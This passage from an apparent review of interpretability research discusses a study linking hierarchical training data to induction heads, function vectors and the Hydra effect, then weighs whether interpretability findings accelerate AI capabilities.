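Rohweder and colleagues responded to the criticism of toy settings by changing the data. In March 2026 they reported that one property of the data, hierarchical structure, was enough to reproduce three phenomena known from larger language models: induction heads, function vectors, and the Hydra effect, in which other parts of a model compensate when a researcher removes one.

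In their small experiment, each sequence has a hidden state that applies throughout, and each segment has its own hidden state, which depends partly on the sequence's. The last token of a segment depends on both, so to predict it well, a model has to combine clues from that segment with clues from earlier ones. A flat version has similar surface statistics but no hidden state for the whole sequence, so earlier segments don't help predict that token.

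All three phenomena were far stronger in models trained on the hierarchical data. The evidence for the Hydra effect was clear when the researchers removed single heads but weaker when they removed whole layers.

They then trained larger models on two artificial corpora. One came from an n-gram process, in which the last few tokens determine the probabilities for the next. The other came from a grammar that builds documents from segments, and segments from sentences. The grammar-trained model developed induction heads after about 6,000 training steps, along a similar course to OLMo-1B, a model trained on ordinary text. Its function vectors strengthened at about the same point, but the researchers did not measure function vectors in OLMo-1B, to save computation. The grammar-trained model also had a larger Hydra effect than OLMo-1B. The n-gram model showed no induction heads, function vectors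 or Hydra effect.

This is good evidence that a suitable artificial dataset can produce several mechanisms together, but it does not support the stronger conclusion that hierarchy is necessary for all three. Transformers also develop induction heads on random lists of keys and values, which have no nested structure.

Those lists do resemble the grammar in requiring a model to learn something from the current context. Each list uses new pairings of keys and values, and the grammar changes which words are common from one document to the next. But the n-gram process uses the same probabilities in every document. A version with new probabilities for each document would help separate the effect of nesting from the effect of having something to learn in context.

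### Whether interpretability speeds up capabilities

Some researchers worry that explanations of how models work will mainly help people build more capable ones. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, an online essay, gives the example of H3, an architecture from December 2022 that can handle longer contexts than a transformer. Its designers drew on Olsson and colleagues' research on induction heads. The worry is greatest for general findings about transformers, because anyone can use them and many more people work on making models more capable than on making them safe.

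In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey and colleagues (2025) present the same possibility as a benefit. They expect that understanding mechanisms better could lead to more efficient architectures, better training and more targeted ways to improve performance, as well as better monitoring and control.

There are reasons to doubt that the effect has been large so far. Elhage and colleagues concluded that superposition did not change the case for using mixture-of-experts models to gain capability. H3's designers built on an explanation of associative recall, but H3 hardly learned the task in Arora and colleagues' small-scale tests. An acknowledgement in a paper shows where an idea came from, but not whether the idea improved the strongest models or whether the designers would have found it anyway.

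Canon layers are better evidence of an effect, because they let models match a standard transformer's benchmark score with less training text. But Allen-Zhu was trying to improve architectures, and mainly compared how well small models did on synthetic tasks, without first working out a circuit. Among the cases here, experiments that link data or architecture to behaviour have helped improve capabilities more than detailed accounts of attention heads and neurons have.

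The choice of question also affects how easily research can be put to other uses. Lindsey's team now concentrates on monitoring and on the causes of unwanted behaviour. This work should have fewer other uses than a general theory of attention, though Lindsey says the team changed focus because of the needs of safety work. Even a narrow tool, such as a probe that warns users about hallucinations, can also supply a reward during training, as in Balsam and McGrath's method. The resulting model would be both more reliable and more capable.
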